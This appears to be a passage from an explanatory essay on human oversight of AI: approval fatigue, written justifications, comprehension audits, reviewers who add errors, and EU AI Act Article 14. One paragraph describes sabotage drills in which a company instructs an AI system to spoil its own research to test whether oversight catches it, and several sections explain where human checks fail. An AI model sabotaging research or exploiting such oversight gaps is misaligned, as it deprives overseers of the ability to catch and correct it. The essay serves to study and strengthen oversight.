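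Operators can catch more dangerous actions when an agent asks for approval less often. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and a proper review takes two minutes, reviewing them all would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. A user who skims them might catch 20 percent of the dangerous ones. If the agent instead asks only about the 20 riskiest actions, reviewing them properly takes 40 minutes. If those 20 include 90 percent of the dangerous actions and the user catches 80 percent of those, the user stops 72 percent of all the dangerous actions. The result depends on how well the agent's developer can identify risky actions in advance, because the user never reviews the rest.

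A system could also require operators to write a reason before each approval. This might interrupt the habit of clicking "yes", and it would give an employer a record to review later. But people could type the same few words every time or have another AI model write the reason for them. Anyone testing this requirement should therefore plant bad requests and count how many people approve them, because longer explanations alone wouldn't show that people were checking.

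*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing the reviewers themselves. Independent auditors would select a piece of work at an AI company, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. The people responsible would then have to explain it without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. Together, they would need to thoroughly understand the design and how the code behaves, and have a good familiarity with the results. They would not have to explain why the AI model itself behaves as it does, because researchers in general often can't.

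If contributors failed an audit, work on that piece and any release that depended on it would stop until they fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose permission to release anything. Auditors could check only a sample of the work and still reach most people. If they examined 5 percent of contributions at random, someone who made 20 a year would have a 64 percent chance of being audited at least once.

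Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code, with fewer human review comments per line. This is consistent with reviewers losing track of the code, although some of it may have needed fewer comments.

Some people expect the prospect of an audit to make operators check more, and cite early research on accountability. But in an experiment with airline pilots, imposed accountability didn't measurably change what the pilots did. An audit might work better because it would have more serious consequences than an experimenter's instructions, but it would still test understanding rather than vigilance. For example, a programmer can correctly explain how a billing function is supposed to work and still miss that it ignores refunds.

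Bodkin and colleagues also discuss a more direct test of vigilance, proposed by Chan and colleagues. A company would instruct an AI system to sabotage the company's research, for example by spoiling an experiment, and see whether the company's oversight caught the attempt. The proposal focuses on automated oversight, but a company could use the same drills to learn what its human reviewers miss.

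### When the human check adds errors

A person who can correct an automatic system can also override it when it is right. Suppose a system makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions. A reviewer catches half of them but wrongly overrides 3 percent of the 980 correct decisions. The 10 remaining errors and 29 new ones make 39, almost twice as many as before. To break even, the reviewer could override at most about 1 percent of the correct decisions, and that limit falls as the system makes fewer errors.

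Medical trials give this argument some support. *AI Consilium* notes that physicians working with the AI in Everett and colleagues' trial did not reliably do better than the AI alone. In another trial, on decisions about patient care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but they took longer and did not reliably beat GPT-4 alone. If the physician adds time but no accuracy, a hospital might reasonably let the AI decide.

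However, counting errors treats them all as equally serious. If each error by the system does ten times as much harm as a mistaken override, the 20 original errors count as 200 and the errors after review count as 129, so the reviewer reduces the total harm. Written cases also give the physician and the AI the same information. At a bedside, the physician may notice something that nobody typed in, and such evidence makes a check independent.

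The harm from wrong overrides also depends on what the reviewer is allowed to do. If the reviewer can only stop the tank's pump and call for a second measurement, a wrong override will cause a delay but can't introduce a wrong level.

People can still oversee a system without reviewing every case. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight of single outputs in real time from oversight of a system's results over days or weeks, which can lead to retraining or redesign. A hospital could use an AI to sort routine scans while radiologists examine a random sample and every case the AI flags as unusual. The sample would keep the radiologists in practice and reveal a rising error rate, though too late for some patients.

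A company that keeps a person in the loop only for appearance gets the drawbacks of both human oversight and full automation. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without any real power to do so. The argument for removing a human check is therefore strongest where someone has measured that the check adds errors, and where those errors are about as serious as the ones it prevents.

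### What the EU requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. Overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The company that supplies the system must also enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on its output, a tendency the Article calls automation bias, especially when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions.

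The experiments suggest that knowing a system can fail is not enough to keep operators checking it. Bahner's students knew their aid could fail, but most of those who had not experienced a failure still missed the first one. A supplier could meet the wording of the awareness requirement with a warning and some training material, but one that took its purpose seriously would stage failures and measure how many people caught them.

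Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration and border control. The benefit will depend on how independent the two checks are.

Article 14 will apply from the same dates as the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, in December 2027 or August 2028.
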